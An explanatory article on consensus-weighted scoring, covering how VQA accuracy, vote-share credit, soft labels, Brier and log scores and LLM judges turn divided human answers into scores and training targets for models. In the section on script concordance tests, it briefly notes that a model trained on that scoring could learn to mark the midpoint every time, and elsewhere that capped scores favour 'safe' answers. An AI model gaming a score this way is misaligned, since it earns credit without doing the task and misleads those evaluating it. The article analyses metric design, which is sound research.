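# Consensus-weighted scoring and how it shapes model answers to contested questions

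## What is consensus-weighted scoring, and why compare a model with many human answers?

Consensus-weighted scoring means grading an answer by how many people gave the same answer. Researchers use it to test and train AI models on questions with no authoritative answer key, such as whether a comment is toxic, what colour a sofa is, or which of two replies is more helpful. They ask a group of people each question, keep all the answers, and give the model a higher score the more people its answer matches.

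The people whose answers form the "consensus" often disagree. *Why Does a Visual Question Have Different Answers?* (Bhattacharya, Li and Gurari, 2019) cites a count in which people gave differing answers to more than half of nearly 500,000 questions about images. Graders can treat that disagreement in quite different ways, and a model trained on their scores will learn different habits depending on which way they choose.

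### One comment, ten readers

Kang and Mussmann (2026) give an example in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*. Ten people read an online comment; six call it toxic and four say it is not. The human answer distribution is the share of people who gave each answer, here 60% "toxic" and 40% "not toxic". Each percentage is that answer's vote share. "Toxic" is the majority answer, which means the most common one, though it may have well under half the votes when a question has many options. "Not toxic" is a minority answer.

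The simplest grading method is to keep the majority label, "toxic", and discard the other four votes. The single correct answer that remains is called a hard label. A model that answers "toxic" scores 1 and a model that answers "not toxic" scores 0, so the comment counts as much as one that all ten people labeled toxic.

A grader who wants to use all ten votes can score each answer by its vote share, so "toxic" gets 0.6 and "not toxic" gets 0.4. Or the grader can ask the model for probabilities and score them by how close they are to 60/40. When the 60/40 split is used as a training target, it is called a soft label.

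The last two methods are both "soft" and neither discards a vote, but they reward different behaviour. Under vote-share credit, a model that answers "toxic" scores 0.6 whether or not it has any information about the four dissenters, and it cannot raise its score by reporting them. Under the distribution target, a model scores best by answering 60/40, and complete confidence in "toxic" scores poorly.

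Kang and Mussmann use the votes differently, to decide how heavily to count each mistake. The weight is the logarithm of the ratio of votes, with one added to each side. This gives about 0.34 for the 6–4 comment and 2.40 for a unanimous one, so getting the unanimous comment wrong counts about seven times as much. On a large set of online comments, a simple word-frequency classifier had an error rate of 5.3% but a weighted error of only 1.8%, so most of its mistakes were on comments that had divided people. This is useful to know about a moderation tool, but the weighted error still grades a single verdict on each comment. Kang and Mussmann explicitly separate it from the question of whether a model's probabilities match the human ones.

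### Short answers, probabilities and free text

The form of a model's output limits what a grader can measure. In visual question answering, where a model answers a question about a picture, the output is a word or short phrase. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) collected ten human answers per question because "white", "tan" and "off-white" may all be right, and because people sometimes directly contradict each other. Its score gives an answer full credit if at least three of the ten people gave that answer. A short answer doesn't show how confident the model is, since a model that assigns 60% probability to "toxic" and one that assigns 99% will both output "toxic".

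A list of probabilities shows that difference, and a grader can compare it with the human shares by arithmetic. Chatbots normally produce free text, which can't be compared this directly because someone has to read it and decide which position or positions it takes. The reader is often an LLM judge, a language model that developers use to grade other models' responses, so the score also depends on how the judge interprets the text.

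### Measuring the gap between two distributions

Write $p$ for the human shares and $q$ for the model's probabilities. Total variation distance adds up the absolute differences and halves the sum:

$$TV(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

If the humans split 60/40 and the model's stated split is 90/10, the two shares each differ by 0.3, and the distance is 0.3. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

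KL divergence measures how badly $q$ stands in for $p$:

$$KL(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

It is zero only when $p$ and $q$ are equal, and it has no upper limit. It is also not symmetrical, so swapping $p$ and $q$ in the 90/10 example changes the result from 0.45 bits to 0.33. In practice, it differs from total variation mainly because it penalizes a model more heavily for giving almost no probability to an answer that many people chose.

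Entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, measures how spread out a single distribution is. A unanimous vote has an entropy of 0 bits, an even split between two answers has 1 bit, and the 60/40 split has 0.97 bits.

| Model's probabilities (toxic / not toxic) | Total variation from 60/40 | KL divergence from 60/40, in bits | Entropy of the model's answer, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.97 |
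| 50 / 50 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| 30 / 70 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| 90 / 10 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 99 / 1 | 0.39 | 1.70 | 0.08 |
| 100 / 0 | 0.40 | infinite | 0 |

The model in the 30/70 row favors the minority answer, yet it has the same total variation distance as the 90/10 model, which favors the majority answer, and a lower KL divergence. Matching the entropy of the human answers doesn't prevent this reversal either, because a 40/60 split has the same entropy as a 60/40 split.

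Ten votes are also a small sample. If the wider public were evenly split, groups of ten would split 5–5 only about a quarter of the time, so a distance of 0.1 from a ten-person vote means very little. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) find that the field is nevertheless moving towards models that predict whole distributions, often with KL divergence or a similar measure as part of the training objective.

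### Why the ten people disagreed

Whether a model should reproduce a 60/40 split depends on what caused it. Suppose the comment plainly breaks a written rule and some readers made mistakes. If each reader works independently and judges such comments correctly 80% of the time, a 6–4 split is sixteen times as likely when the six are right as when the four are. A grader with no other information should be about 94% sure of the majority answer. The hard label is a good choice here, because a model that learned to put 40% on "not toxic" would be learning the readers' mistakes.

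Unclear questions produce a different sort of split. One question in Bhattacharya and colleagues' data, "Where are the baby elephants?", drew the answers "right", "on the grass" and "next to mom and dad". None of these answers is a mistake, and they don't conflict. The sensible fix is to rewrite the question. Until someone does, the vote shares mostly reflect how people read it. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) distinguish this problem from cases where the material itself lacks the answer, which rewording the instructions can't fix.

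Finally, all ten readers may have fully understood the comment and still disagree about how much rudeness is acceptable in a public argument. In that case, the 60/40 split reflects differences in their judgements or values. This is the clearest example of a contested question, which is one that informed people answer differently for reasons other than carelessness.

Researchers disagree about how to handle subjectivity in labels. Harvey and colleagues list clearer instructions among the remedies, which in practice means that somebody decides whose standard applies. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues instead that variation from human subjectivity should not be eliminated. The right choice probably depends on what the labels are for. A platform enforcing one published rule needs one standard, but a developer who wants to know how the public sees a comment would lose that information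 by imposing one.

Most of the evidence suggests that carelessness explains the smaller part of the disagreement between people's answers. Bhattacharya and colleagues took 44,955 questions about images that ten people had not all answered identically, and asked five crowd workers per question to tick every reason for the differences. At least two workers ticked ambiguity for 81.3% of the questions, differing levels of detail ("plane" against "Boeing") for 72.9%, synonyms for 68.3%, and spam, meaning an inadequate answer to an easy question, for 1.1%. More than half the questions had three reasons at once. The workers were guessing why other people's answers differed, and spam is only one kind of error, so the 1.1% is not an estimate of all error. For a task closer to what chatbots do, *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* reports that people disagreed on over 30% of examples in two datasets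 of human preferences between AI responses, and that pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases.

However, Xu and Jurgens cite a finding that annotators gave inconsistent responses around 25% of the time across four language tasks. Some of a 6–4 split may therefore come from people who would vote differently next week. Asking the same people twice would help separate wavering from settled disagreement, but Harvey and colleagues note that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main computational linguistics archive report doing so.

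### Consensus keys in psychological tests

Psychologists scored people this way well before anyone applied the idea to chatbots. A test of emotional intelligence might ask what emotion a face shows, and experts do not always agree on the answer. The designers of the MSCEIT, the best-known ability test of this kind, based the answer key on the responses of a norm group, a large sample of people who had taken the test. In *Emotional Intelligence as a Standard Intelligence* (2001), Mayer, Salovey and colleagues explained the rule, which is the same as vote-share credit. If 0.56 of the sample see moderate happiness in a face, a test-taker who agrees gains 0.56.

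*Bias in Consensus Scoring, with Examples from Ability Emotional Intelligence Tests* (Barchard and Russell, 2006) compares this with majority-only scoring. In its example, 5% of the norm group call a face happy, 60% sad, 20% scared and 15% angry, so "scared" earns 0.20 by vote share and nothing under the majority rule. Barchard and Russell showed that majority-only scoring tends to lower a smaller group's average score when its most common answer differs from the larger group's. Vote-share scoring does not do this in general, but it does when each group agrees internally and the groups disagree with each other. If the six and the four in the toxicity example came from two such communities, the smaller one would have a lower average score under both rules.

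An obvious objection is that consensus scoring can penalize unusually perceptive people. Suppose a face really is scared, but only a fifth of people notice. Someone who sees the fear earns 0.20, while someone who gives the most popular answer earns 0.60. In 2001, the psychologists Roberts, Zeidner and Matthews raised a version of this objection, suggesting that the test might measure conformity and that the nonconformist is sometimes the emotionally intelligent one. Mayer and colleagues replied that emotional meanings are largely shared, so even an inventive artist has to know how most people will react. They also had 21 emotion researchers answer the questions. When they scored over 2,000 test-takers using the researchers' answers and again using the general consensus, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.98.

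That correlation is a weaker answer than it looks, because Mayer and colleagues themselves argue that emotion experts gain their expertise partly by studying what the group thinks. If so, the two keys would share any blind spot. Fiori, Antonietti and colleagues (2014), in *What Is the Ability Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT) Good for?*, examined the responses of 729 people and found the items too easy to distinguish among those high in ability. This is roughly what one would expect if the key can't reward answers that are more perceptive than the common ones.

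The test's designers have since changed their approach. For the MSCEIT 2, described in *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2*, Mayer, Caruso and colleagues (2025) gave eight psychologists manuals of relevant research, had them discuss their disagreements, and dropped the items the psychologists could not settle. This seems right for an ability test, but it offers little for grading answers to contested questions, because it would remove those questions.

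### Four forms of hedging

Partial credit can also reward test-takers for avoiding the ends of a scale, as script concordance tests in medical education show. In these tests, examinees read a case, learn a new fact, and mark on a five-point scale how far it raises or lowers the likelihood of a diagnosis. Examiners score each answer by dividing the number of panel experts who chose it by the number who chose the most popular answer. In the worked example in *Online clinical reasoning assessment with the Script Concordance test*, answers chosen by six, three and one of ten experts earn 1, a half and a sixth. Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage reanalysed such scores in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test* and found that an examinee who marked the midpoint on every item would have beaten most of those who used the scale properly. Researchers now give these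 tests to language models; *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* describes a set of 750 questions, on which the best of four models from 2024 scored 63.6%. A model trained with this scoring could also learn to choose the midpoint every time.

Hedging is any response that avoids full commitment to one answer, and marking the midpoint is a safe way to do it. Averaging can produce the same answer for a different reason. If five people rate a joke 1 out of 5 and five rate it 5, a model that minimises squared error will answer 3, a rating that nobody gave, because 3 has an average squared error of 4, compared with 8 for either 1 or 5.

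A model can also hedge by spreading probability, for example 60% "toxic" and 40% "not toxic", or by describing several positions, for example that many readers would take the comment as an insult while others would see rough political humour. Unlike with a bare 3 on a scale, the reader can see from either response that people disagree. But the written version usually leaves out the proportions, so the same sentence could describe a 60/40 split or a 97/3 one.

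## How does VQA accuracy turn ten human answers into a score?

VQA accuracy, the score that Agrawal and colleagues designed for their visual questions, gives partial credit for agreement, but only up to a point. It depends on how many of the ten people gave the model's answer:

$$\text{accuracy} = \min\left(\frac{\text{number of people who gave that answer}}{3},\ 1\right)$$

The official evaluation code adds a step because Agrawal and colleagues wanted to compare models with people. A person's answer can't count as a match for itself, so it can only be compared with the other nine. To score models in a similar way, the code removes one of the ten human answers, applies the formula to the other nine, repeats this for each of the ten answers, and averages the results.

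Suppose $n$ people gave the model's answer. In $n$ of the ten rounds, the code removes one of the matches and leaves $n-1$. In the other $10-n$ rounds, all $n$ matches remain. The score is therefore

$$s(n) = \frac{n}{10}\min\left(\frac{n-1}{3},1\right) + \frac{10-n}{10}\min\left(\frac{n}{3},1\right)$$

For example, suppose three of the ten human answers match the model's answer, and each scoring round omits a different human answer. Three rounds omit a match, so two matches remain and the model gets two thirds credit. The other seven rounds keep all three matches and give full credit. The average over the ten rounds is 90%.

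| People who gave the model's answer | Short formula | Official score | Vote share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 33% | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 67% | 60% | 20% |
| 3 | 100% | 90% | 30% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Even with the averaging, the comparison between models and people isn't quite fair. When the ten answers split 7–3, each person in the minority matches only two of the other nine answers and scores 67%, while a model that gives the same answer scores 90%.

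Papers print different versions of the formula. For TextVQA, a set of questions about text in images, *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models* (2025) writes out the full averaging, while *Describe Anything Model for Visual Question Answering on Text-rich Images* (2025) gives the short formula. The two versions' scores never differ by more than ten points on a question.

### Exact matching, after some tidying

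A model's answer matches a human answer only if the text is identical, so the code first removes trivial differences from both. According to VQA's *Results Format Overview*, it puts everything in lower case, turns number words into digits, drops "a", "an" and "the", and restores missing apostrophes ("dont" becomes "don't"). It replaces most punctuation with spaces but keeps colons, because they often appear in times such as 2:50. "The two dogs." therefore matches "2 dogs", but "couch" doesn't match "sofa", and "hot dog" doesn't match "hot dogs".

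Agrawal and colleagues rejected more forgiving measures. Measures of word similarity tend to group words that appear in similar contexts, which would make "left" a near match for "right". Measures from machine translation compare sequences of words, but 89% of the answers about photographs were a single word. Ten years later, *StaR-KVQA* (2025), which tests models on questions that need outside knowledge, uses the same formula and gives the same reasons.

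The score treats differences in wording as disagreement, even when the answers mean the same thing. Agrawal and colleagues found that people scored by this method averaged 83% overall, but only 73% on questions whose answers were neither yes/no nor a number. They suggest that synonyms and plurals may explain some of that gap.

### What the cap does to a divided question

*Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (Mañas, Krojer and Agrawal, 2023) gives the example of the question "Is this where boats are supposed to be?", which received six human answers of "no" and four of "yes". VQA accuracy scores both answers at 100%, whereas credit proportional to vote share would give "no" 60% and "yes" 40%.

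The score rewards an answer that enough people share, even if it isn't the majority answer. On a 6–4 or 5–5 split, both answers earn full credit, so a model gains nothing by knowing which side is larger. The majority answer starts to score higher at 7–3, where the minority answer earns 90%, and at 9–1 the minority answer earns only 30%. Descriptions of the metric often miss this. *Differential Multimodal Transformers* (2025) calls it a "majority-voting system", and *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of vision-language models, says it rewards agreement with the annotator majority, although the formula each one prints doesn't require a majority.

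Because of the cap, either answer can score well alone, but a response that mentions both does not. "No, though some people would say yes" accurately describes the boat question, but it scores zero because none of the ten people typed it. A noncommittal answer can earn credit only if annotators used it, as a few did with "maybe". They had little encouragement to do so, because Agrawal and colleagues had told them to answer matter-of-factly and avoid "inserting your opinion".

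The cap also hides disagreement among the people answering. Agrawal and colleagues report human agreement of about 96% on yes/no questions, but that figure can't distinguish questions everyone answered alike from questions that split people evenly. On a 5–5 split, each person's answer matches four of the other nine, so all ten score 100%. Mañas and colleagues later found that 38% of the yes/no questions in their own tests had both "yes" and "no" among the human answers. Some of those were presumably 9–1 splits with one careless answer, but the disagreements can't be differences in wording.

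Unanimity is unusual. *The Wisdom of MaSSeS* (Jolly, Pezzelle and colleagues, 2018) found that all ten people gave the same answer on 35% of questions in the original VQA dataset, 33% in its successor, VQA 2.0, and only 3% in VizWiz, a dataset of questions from blind people. Weaker agreement is much more common. *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (2021) reports that at least three people gave the same answer on 93% of VQA 2.0 questions, so a model that could guess what people would type could score at least 90% on nearly every question.

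This condition makes comparisons with human accuracy slightly odd. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (Gurari, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports how many people gave the most popular answer to each question. From these figures, a model that always gave that answer would average about 93%. The people averaged 75% because they gave their own answers instead of predicting everyone else's. A model could therefore beat the human score on VizWiz by a wide margin without detecting anything in the images that people had missed.

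### Diced, cubed or squares

Jolly and colleagues argued for replacing the metric. Their main example is a picture of vegetables with the question "How is the veggies being cut?" Four people answered "diced", two "cubed", two "squares" and one "with knife", and the tenth gave a different answer. VQA accuracy gives "diced" 100%, "cubed" and "squares" 60% each, and "with knife" 30%, although the first three describe much the same thing.

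The score has drawn several objections. It doesn't account for whether an answer is the most popular one, or whether the competing answers are synonyms or opposites. The threshold of three makes sense for ten annotators but not for five or twenty. And when no answer to a question has four votes, even a perfect model can't score 100% on it, so a low average may reflect the dataset as much as the model.

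MaSSeS, a proposed replacement for VQA accuracy, starts by dividing the votes for the model's answer by the votes for the most popular answer. "Diced" now earns 1, "cubed" a half, and "with knife" a quarter. Medical educators use the same rule in script concordance tests. The rule guarantees that some answer earns full marks, and on a 6–4 split it gives the minority answer 0.67 instead of the 1 it earns under VQA accuracy.

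MaSSeS then multiplies this by a measure of how much people agreed, which runs from 0 when all ten answers differ to 1 when all ten are the same. Jolly and colleagues define this measure using the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into another. In all their worked examples, it equals the votes for the top answer, minus one, divided by nine, so four votes for "diced" give 0.33. Before measuring agreement, MaSSeS also merges answers with similar meanings, using word embeddings, which are numerical representations of words learned from text.

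The scores depend heavily on how similar two answers must be to merge. Under the stricter of the two thresholds that Jolly and colleagues tried, the vegetable answers stay separate and "diced" scores 0.33. Under the looser one, all ten answers merge and each scores 1, including "with knife". The looser threshold also merged all the answers in another of their examples, where people were split between "yes" and "no". Agrawal and colleagues avoided word similarity because of the same problem with "left" and "right".

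The stricter version has a different drawback. It lowers the score of every answer to a contested question, on the assumption that disagreement makes the question unreliable. On the boat question, "no" would earn about 0.56 and "yes" about 0.37. This puts the majority answer ahead, which resolves the first objection, but a model still gains nothing by recognising that people disagree.

### From test score to training target

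The metric affects what models learn only when developers train on it or on something similar. At first, most developers instead trained on a hard label, the most common of the ten answers, and penalised any probability the model gave to the others. On the boat question, "yes" counted as wrong in training but earned full marks on the test.

Ilievski and Feng (2017), in *A Simple Loss Function*, tried to close this gap with what they called soft cross-entropy. It weights each human answer by its vote share $w_i$ and penalises the model for giving that answer a low probability $p_i$:

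$$L = -\sum_i w_i \log p_i$$

This loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the vote shares, so the ideal output for the boat question is 60% "no" and 40% "yes". VQA accuracy on the validation set rose from 46.8% to 48.0% for a simple model and from 58.8% to 60.4% for a stronger one. VQA accuracy scores only each model's top answer, so the gain doesn't show that the probabilities moved closer to the vote shares.

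Teney, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Tips and Tricks for Visual Question Answering*, trained on the score itself. Their model had a fixed list of 3,129 possible answers, and for each one it learned to predict the VQA accuracy that the answer would earn. The two designs use different output functions. A softmax, the usual choice, forces the outputs to sum to one, so raising one answer lowers the rest. Teney and colleagues used sigmoids, which keep each output between 0 and 1 but let it move independently of the others. For an answer with true score $s$ and predicted score $\hat{s}$, the loss is

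$$L = -s\log\hat{s} - (1-s)\log(1-\hat{s})$$

The best prediction here is the average score the answer would earn on questions like this one. The three kinds of target look quite different for the vegetable question:

| Answer (votes) | Hard label | Vote shares | VQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| diced (4) | 1 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| cubed (2) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| squares (2) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| with knife (1) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
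| one other answer (1) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Total | 1 | 1.0 | 2.8 |

The last column doesn't sum to one and doesn't need to. An output of 0.6 for "cubed" is an estimate of credit, which here corresponds to two people in ten giving that answer. A model could also output 0.6 if it assigned a 60% chance to everyone saying "cubed" and a 40% chance to nobody saying it. In neither case did 60% of people give the answer. On the boat question, the targets for "yes" and "no" are both 1, so the outputs of a model that learned them perfectly wouldn't show which answer was more common. Rescaling the outputs to sum to one wouldn't recover that information, because the result would be 50/50.

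Training with sigmoids and soft scores raised the full model's validation accuracy to 63.2%, from 60.5% with a softmax trained on single answers. That comparison changes both the output function and the targets. Teney and colleagues also tested the targets alone, using a weaker version of the model with several other improvements removed. It scored 55.4% with soft targets, 54.3% when every answer with any credit counted as fully correct, and 53.4% when only answers with full credit counted. Soft targets therefore added one or two points, compared with nearly four from better image features.

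The system won the 2017 VQA Challenge. The supplement to *Tips and Tricks for Visual Question Answering* reports a final score of 70.3% from an ensemble of 30 networks, against 68.1% for the next-best entry in its comparison table. It lists the sigmoid outputs and soft scores among the model's most critical components. *Syntax Tree Constrained Graph Network for Visual Question Answering* (2023) still trains on targets of this kind, using the short formula.

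### Current benchmarks and LLM graders

*From Pixels to Prompts* lists VQA 2.0, OK-VQA (questions that need outside knowledge) and VizWiz as benchmarks that use consensus scoring, and researchers also use it for TextVQA. Other benchmarks use different rules. GQA, whose questions come from structured descriptions of scenes, requires an exact match with one answer. DocVQA, which tests document reading, gives partial credit for answers spelled similarly to a reference answer, and ChartQA has its own relaxed rule.

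Recent training methods have moved further from consensus-weighted scoring. *UniPercept* (2025) uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and learns from a reward. For visual questions, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. *CLEAR* (2026) has a language model grade each answer from 0 to 1 against a single reference answer. Like VQA accuracy, it gives partial credit, but for answers that have the right idea with small errors of phrasing or detail. Human disagreement can't affect the grade, because the grader gets at most one human answer.

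Mañas and colleagues tried to replace exact matching while keeping the ten human answers. Modern models write their answers freely instead of picking from a list, so they often give a correct answer that none of the ten people gave. In about 16% of 22,100 test cases, at least four of five human raters judged an answer correct even though it scored below half marks on VQA accuracy. In under 2%, raters rejected an answer that had scored above half marks. The researchers also examined 400 correct answers that had scored too low. The most common reason was that the question had several good answers (34%), followed by too much or too little detail (28%) and synonyms (21%).

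The LAVE metric uses an LLM judge that sees the question, the human answers and the model's answer, but not the image. The judge explains its reasoning and then gives a rating of 1, 2 or 3, which becomes a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, LAVE had a rank correlation of 0.69 with human ratings, compared with 0.60 for VQA accuracy. The judge could be too lenient, accepting "sink" as an answer to "What is this kind of sink called?" The judges were 2023 models, and a current model would probably make fewer such mistakes.

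On yes/no questions the old metric did better, with a correlation of 0.91 against 0.88. Mañas and colleagues attribute this to questions with both "yes" and "no" among the human answers, which made the judge's ratings less consistent. Synonyms aren't a problem on yes/no questions, so an LLM has little to add, and it has to decide how to interpret disagreement among the human answers.

LAVE's prompt includes worked examples of how to score answers. The example for the boat question rates "no" as ambiguous and gives it half marks, where VQA accuracy gives 100%. An answer given by seven of ten people gets full marks, while an answer given by only one gets zero, where VQA accuracy gives 30%. For ordinary test questions, LAVE also deletes any human answer with less than a quarter of the votes of the most popular one, so on a 9–1 split the judge isn't shown the minority answer. Deleting rare answers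 improved the match with human ratings, probably because many were noise, but it also pulls the score towards the majority and removes minority views along with mistakes.

LAVE is more tolerant of vague answers than exact matching. In another worked example, annotators count two, three or four people in a picture, and "a few" earns half marks where exact matching would give it zero. This tolerance doesn't extend to yes/no questions, where the judge has instructions to mark anything other than "yes" or "no" as incorrect. A model that correctly reported a 6–4 split on the boat question would therefore score zero.

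### "Unanswerable" as a scored answer

VizWiz gives models a way to decline. Its questions come from blind people who took a photo with their phone and asked about it aloud, such as what kind of soup was in a tin. They couldn't check their photos, so many were blurred or missed the object. Gurari and colleagues told the annotators to write "unsuitable image" if the picture was too poor and "unanswerable" if it didn't contain the answer. For 29% of the questions, at least half the annotators chose one of these responses. *Vision And Text Transformer For Predicting Answerability On Visual Question Answering* (2026) reports that 27% of the training questions and 32% of the validation questions in the 2020 release are unanswerable.

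VQA accuracy treats "unanswerable" like any other answer. If four of the ten people wrote it, a model that writes it scores 100%. Models trained only on the older VQA 2.0 data scored about 7% on the unanswerable questions, while those trained on VizWiz scored about 80%. The VizWiz-trained models scored only about 27% on the largest group, answerable questions whose answers were not yes, no or a number. Unanswerable questions made up roughly a third of the test but, by the published figures, accounted for nearly 60% of these models' total points. Most of the models' apparent progress in answering blind people's questions therefore came from recognising when a question had no answer.

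That is a useful skill, since a confident wrong answer about a medicine bottle could do real harm. But the partial credit also rewards declining when most people could answer. In one case from Jolly and colleagues, eight people identified a tea as ginger peach, in three different wordings, and two wrote "unanswerable". A model that answered "unanswerable" scored 60%, the same as "ginger peach tea" would have scored, because each answer had two votes. MaSSeS, which merges the three wordings, gave "unanswerable" a score of 0.19.

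Gurari and colleagues also set a task in which a model only has to judge whether a question can be answered from the photo. They scored it by average precision, which measures how well the model's confidence ranks the unanswerable questions above the others. Their best system scored 72, compared with 31 for an existing tool built to detect irrelevant questions. This score reflects how confident the model is, which a single typed answer can't show, but only about whether the photo contains enough information. The annotators had no label for questions on which people disagree even though the photo is clear.

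## Which answer earns the most under each scoring rule?

Training on a score moves a model towards the behaviour that scores highest. We can therefore predict a scoring rule's effect by finding its best response, the answer or mix of answers with the highest expected score. Most of the examples below use a question that six in ten people answer with A, three with B and one with C, so the human shares are $p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$. We first assume that the model can predict these shares exactly.

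### Credit for one answer

Suppose the model gives one answer and the grader pays it that answer's vote share. If the model gives answer $i$ with probability $q_i$, its expected score is

$$\sum_i q_i p_i = 0.6\,q_A + 0.3\,q_B + 0.1\,q_C$$

Always answering A earns 0.60. A model that samples its answers in the same proportions as the people earns $0.6^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.46$. The score is linear in the model's probabilities, so each percentage point moved from B to A adds 0.003 however much A already has, and the score can keep rising until A reaches 100%.

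Partial credit for a single answer therefore doesn't train a model to spread its answers. B earns 0.3, which is more than C earns but less than A, so the model scores highest by always choosing A. If answers tie exactly, every mix of them earns the same, so the model gets no extra reward for reproducing the split.

The same arithmetic applies if the model states a probability for each answer, and the grader picks one of the ten people at random and awards the probability the model gave to that person's answer. Statisticians call this the linear score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) warn in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that, "despite its intuitive appeal", it rewards forecasters for overstating the probability of the outcomes they think most likely.

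In reinforcement learning, this pressure acts gradually. In an idealised version, an answer becomes more likely when its credit is above the model's current average, and less likely when it is below. A model that starts at 60/30/10 averages 0.46, so A becomes more likely while B and C become less likely. This raises the average, which leaves B's credit even further below it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this sort of collapse to the goal of maximising expected reward, rather than to too little exploration, the usual explanation. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the probability that the model gave to the outcome. A model that answers 60/30/10 would then earn exactly 1 for any answer. A model that gave B only 15% of the time would earn 2 for each B, so it would learn to give B more often.

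Developers usually also penalise the model for moving away from a reference model, such as its version before this stage of training. With the usual KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the model does best by multiplying each reference probability by $e^{p_i/\beta}$ and rescaling the results to sum to one. If the reference model answers 60/30/10, a penalty of strength 1 leads to about 68/25/7, while a penalty of strength 0.1 gives A over 97%. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that weak penalties tend to produce concentrated answers whichever direction of KL divergence the developer uses. Training on human preferences can amplify majorities in a similar way.

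### How the VQA cap can favour a safe answer

VQA accuracy narrows these differences by giving full credit to an answer with four or more votes and 90% to an answer with three. On the 6–3–1 question, A earns 1.00, B 0.90 and C 0.30. Always answering A still earns the most, but answering in proportion to the votes earns 0.90 on average, which lowers the score by a tenth instead of nearly a quarter.

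The cap has a stranger effect when the model is unsure how people voted. Suppose a photo shows a sofa in poor light, and the model assigns equal probability to two cases. In one, seven people typed "white" and three typed "beige". In the other, two typed "white", three typed "beige" and five typed "tan".

| Answer | Votes, case 1 | Votes, case 2 | Average VQA accuracy | Average vote share | Chance of being the majority answer |
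|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| white | 7 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 50% |
| beige | 3 | 3 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0% |
| tan | 0 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 50% |

"White" is the best answer under vote share, but "beige" is best under VQA accuracy, even though it isn't the majority answer in either case. VQA accuracy is capped, so "white" scores no higher with seven votes than with four, but it scores 40 points lower with only two. Under this rule, "white" becomes the better answer only if the model is more than 75% sure that it is in the first case.

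This is hedging by choosing a safe answer. These vote counts are invented, and real cases may be rare, but the same logic favours any word that a few people reliably type.

### Rules that reward the true shares

A scoring rule for stated probabilities is proper if stating the true probabilities gives the best expected score. Gneiting and Raftery call it strictly proper if no other probabilities do equally well. Ordinary accuracy, which gives a score of 1 when the model's most probable answer is right, is proper but not strictly proper. On the 6–3–1 question, a model that states 60/30/10 and one that states 100/0/0 both have an expected score of 0.60, because A is the most probable answer in each.

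The Brier score is strictly proper. If the model states $q$ and a randomly chosen person answered $i$, the score is

$$S(q,i) = 2q_i - \sum_j q_j^2 - 1$$

The first term is twice the linear score. The sum of squares charges the model for concentrating its probability, which is the cost that the linear score lacks. Averaging over the people and rearranging gives

$$\sum_i p_i\,S(q,i) = \sum_j p_j^2 - 1 - \sum_j (q_j - p_j)^2$$

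Only the last part depends on the model's answer. It is zero when $q = p$ and lowers the score otherwise. At 60/30/10, a small shift from B to A increases the first term and the penalty by the same amount.

The logarithmic score is the log of the probability that the model gave to the person's answer. Its expected value is

$$\sum_i p_i \log_2 q_i = -H(p) - KL(p\,\|\,q)$$

The entropy $H(p)$ depends only on people's answers, and the KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the true shares are again the unique best response. Ilievski and Feng used this score with the sign reversed, called soft cross-entropy, for visual questions.

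| Model's probabilities (A / B / C) | Linear score | Top-answer accuracy | Brier score | Log score, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 / 0 | **0.60** | **0.60** | −0.80 | −∞ |
| 80 / 10 / 10 | 0.52 | **0.60** | −0.62 | −1.52 |
| 60 / 30 / 10 | 0.46 | **0.60** | **−0.54** | **−1.30** |
| 33 / 33 / 33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.67 | −1.58 |
| 30 / 60 / 10 | 0.37 | 0.30 | −0.72 | −1.60 |

The same answer does best under the Brier and log scores, but the two scores penalize the other answers differently. Complete confidence in A has the worst Brier score in the table by a small margin, but its log score is infinitely bad because somebody gave an answer that the model had ruled out. The log score therefore heavily penalizes a model that overlooks a rare answer, even one that an annotator typed by mistake.

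The answer that minimises total variation distance depends on whether the model is scored against pooled shares or individual votes. Measured against the pooled shares of all ten people, the distance is zero at 60/30/10, as it should be. But many datasets keep only one person's answer to each question. The distance between the model's probabilities and a single vote for $i$ is $1 - q_i$, so averaging it over people gives one minus the linear score. A developer who minimised this average would train the model to answer 100/0/0. The Brier and log scores avoid this problem because their best response is the same whether the model is scored against one person at a time or against the pooled shares.

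### Forward and reverse KL divergence

The KL divergence in the log score, $KL(p\,\|\,q)$, is called forward KL. Swapping the two distributions gives reverse KL, $KL(q\,\|\,p)$. Textbooks call forward KL "mode-covering" because it pushes a model to give some probability to every common answer, and reverse KL "mode-seeking" because it lets a model concentrate its probability on one.

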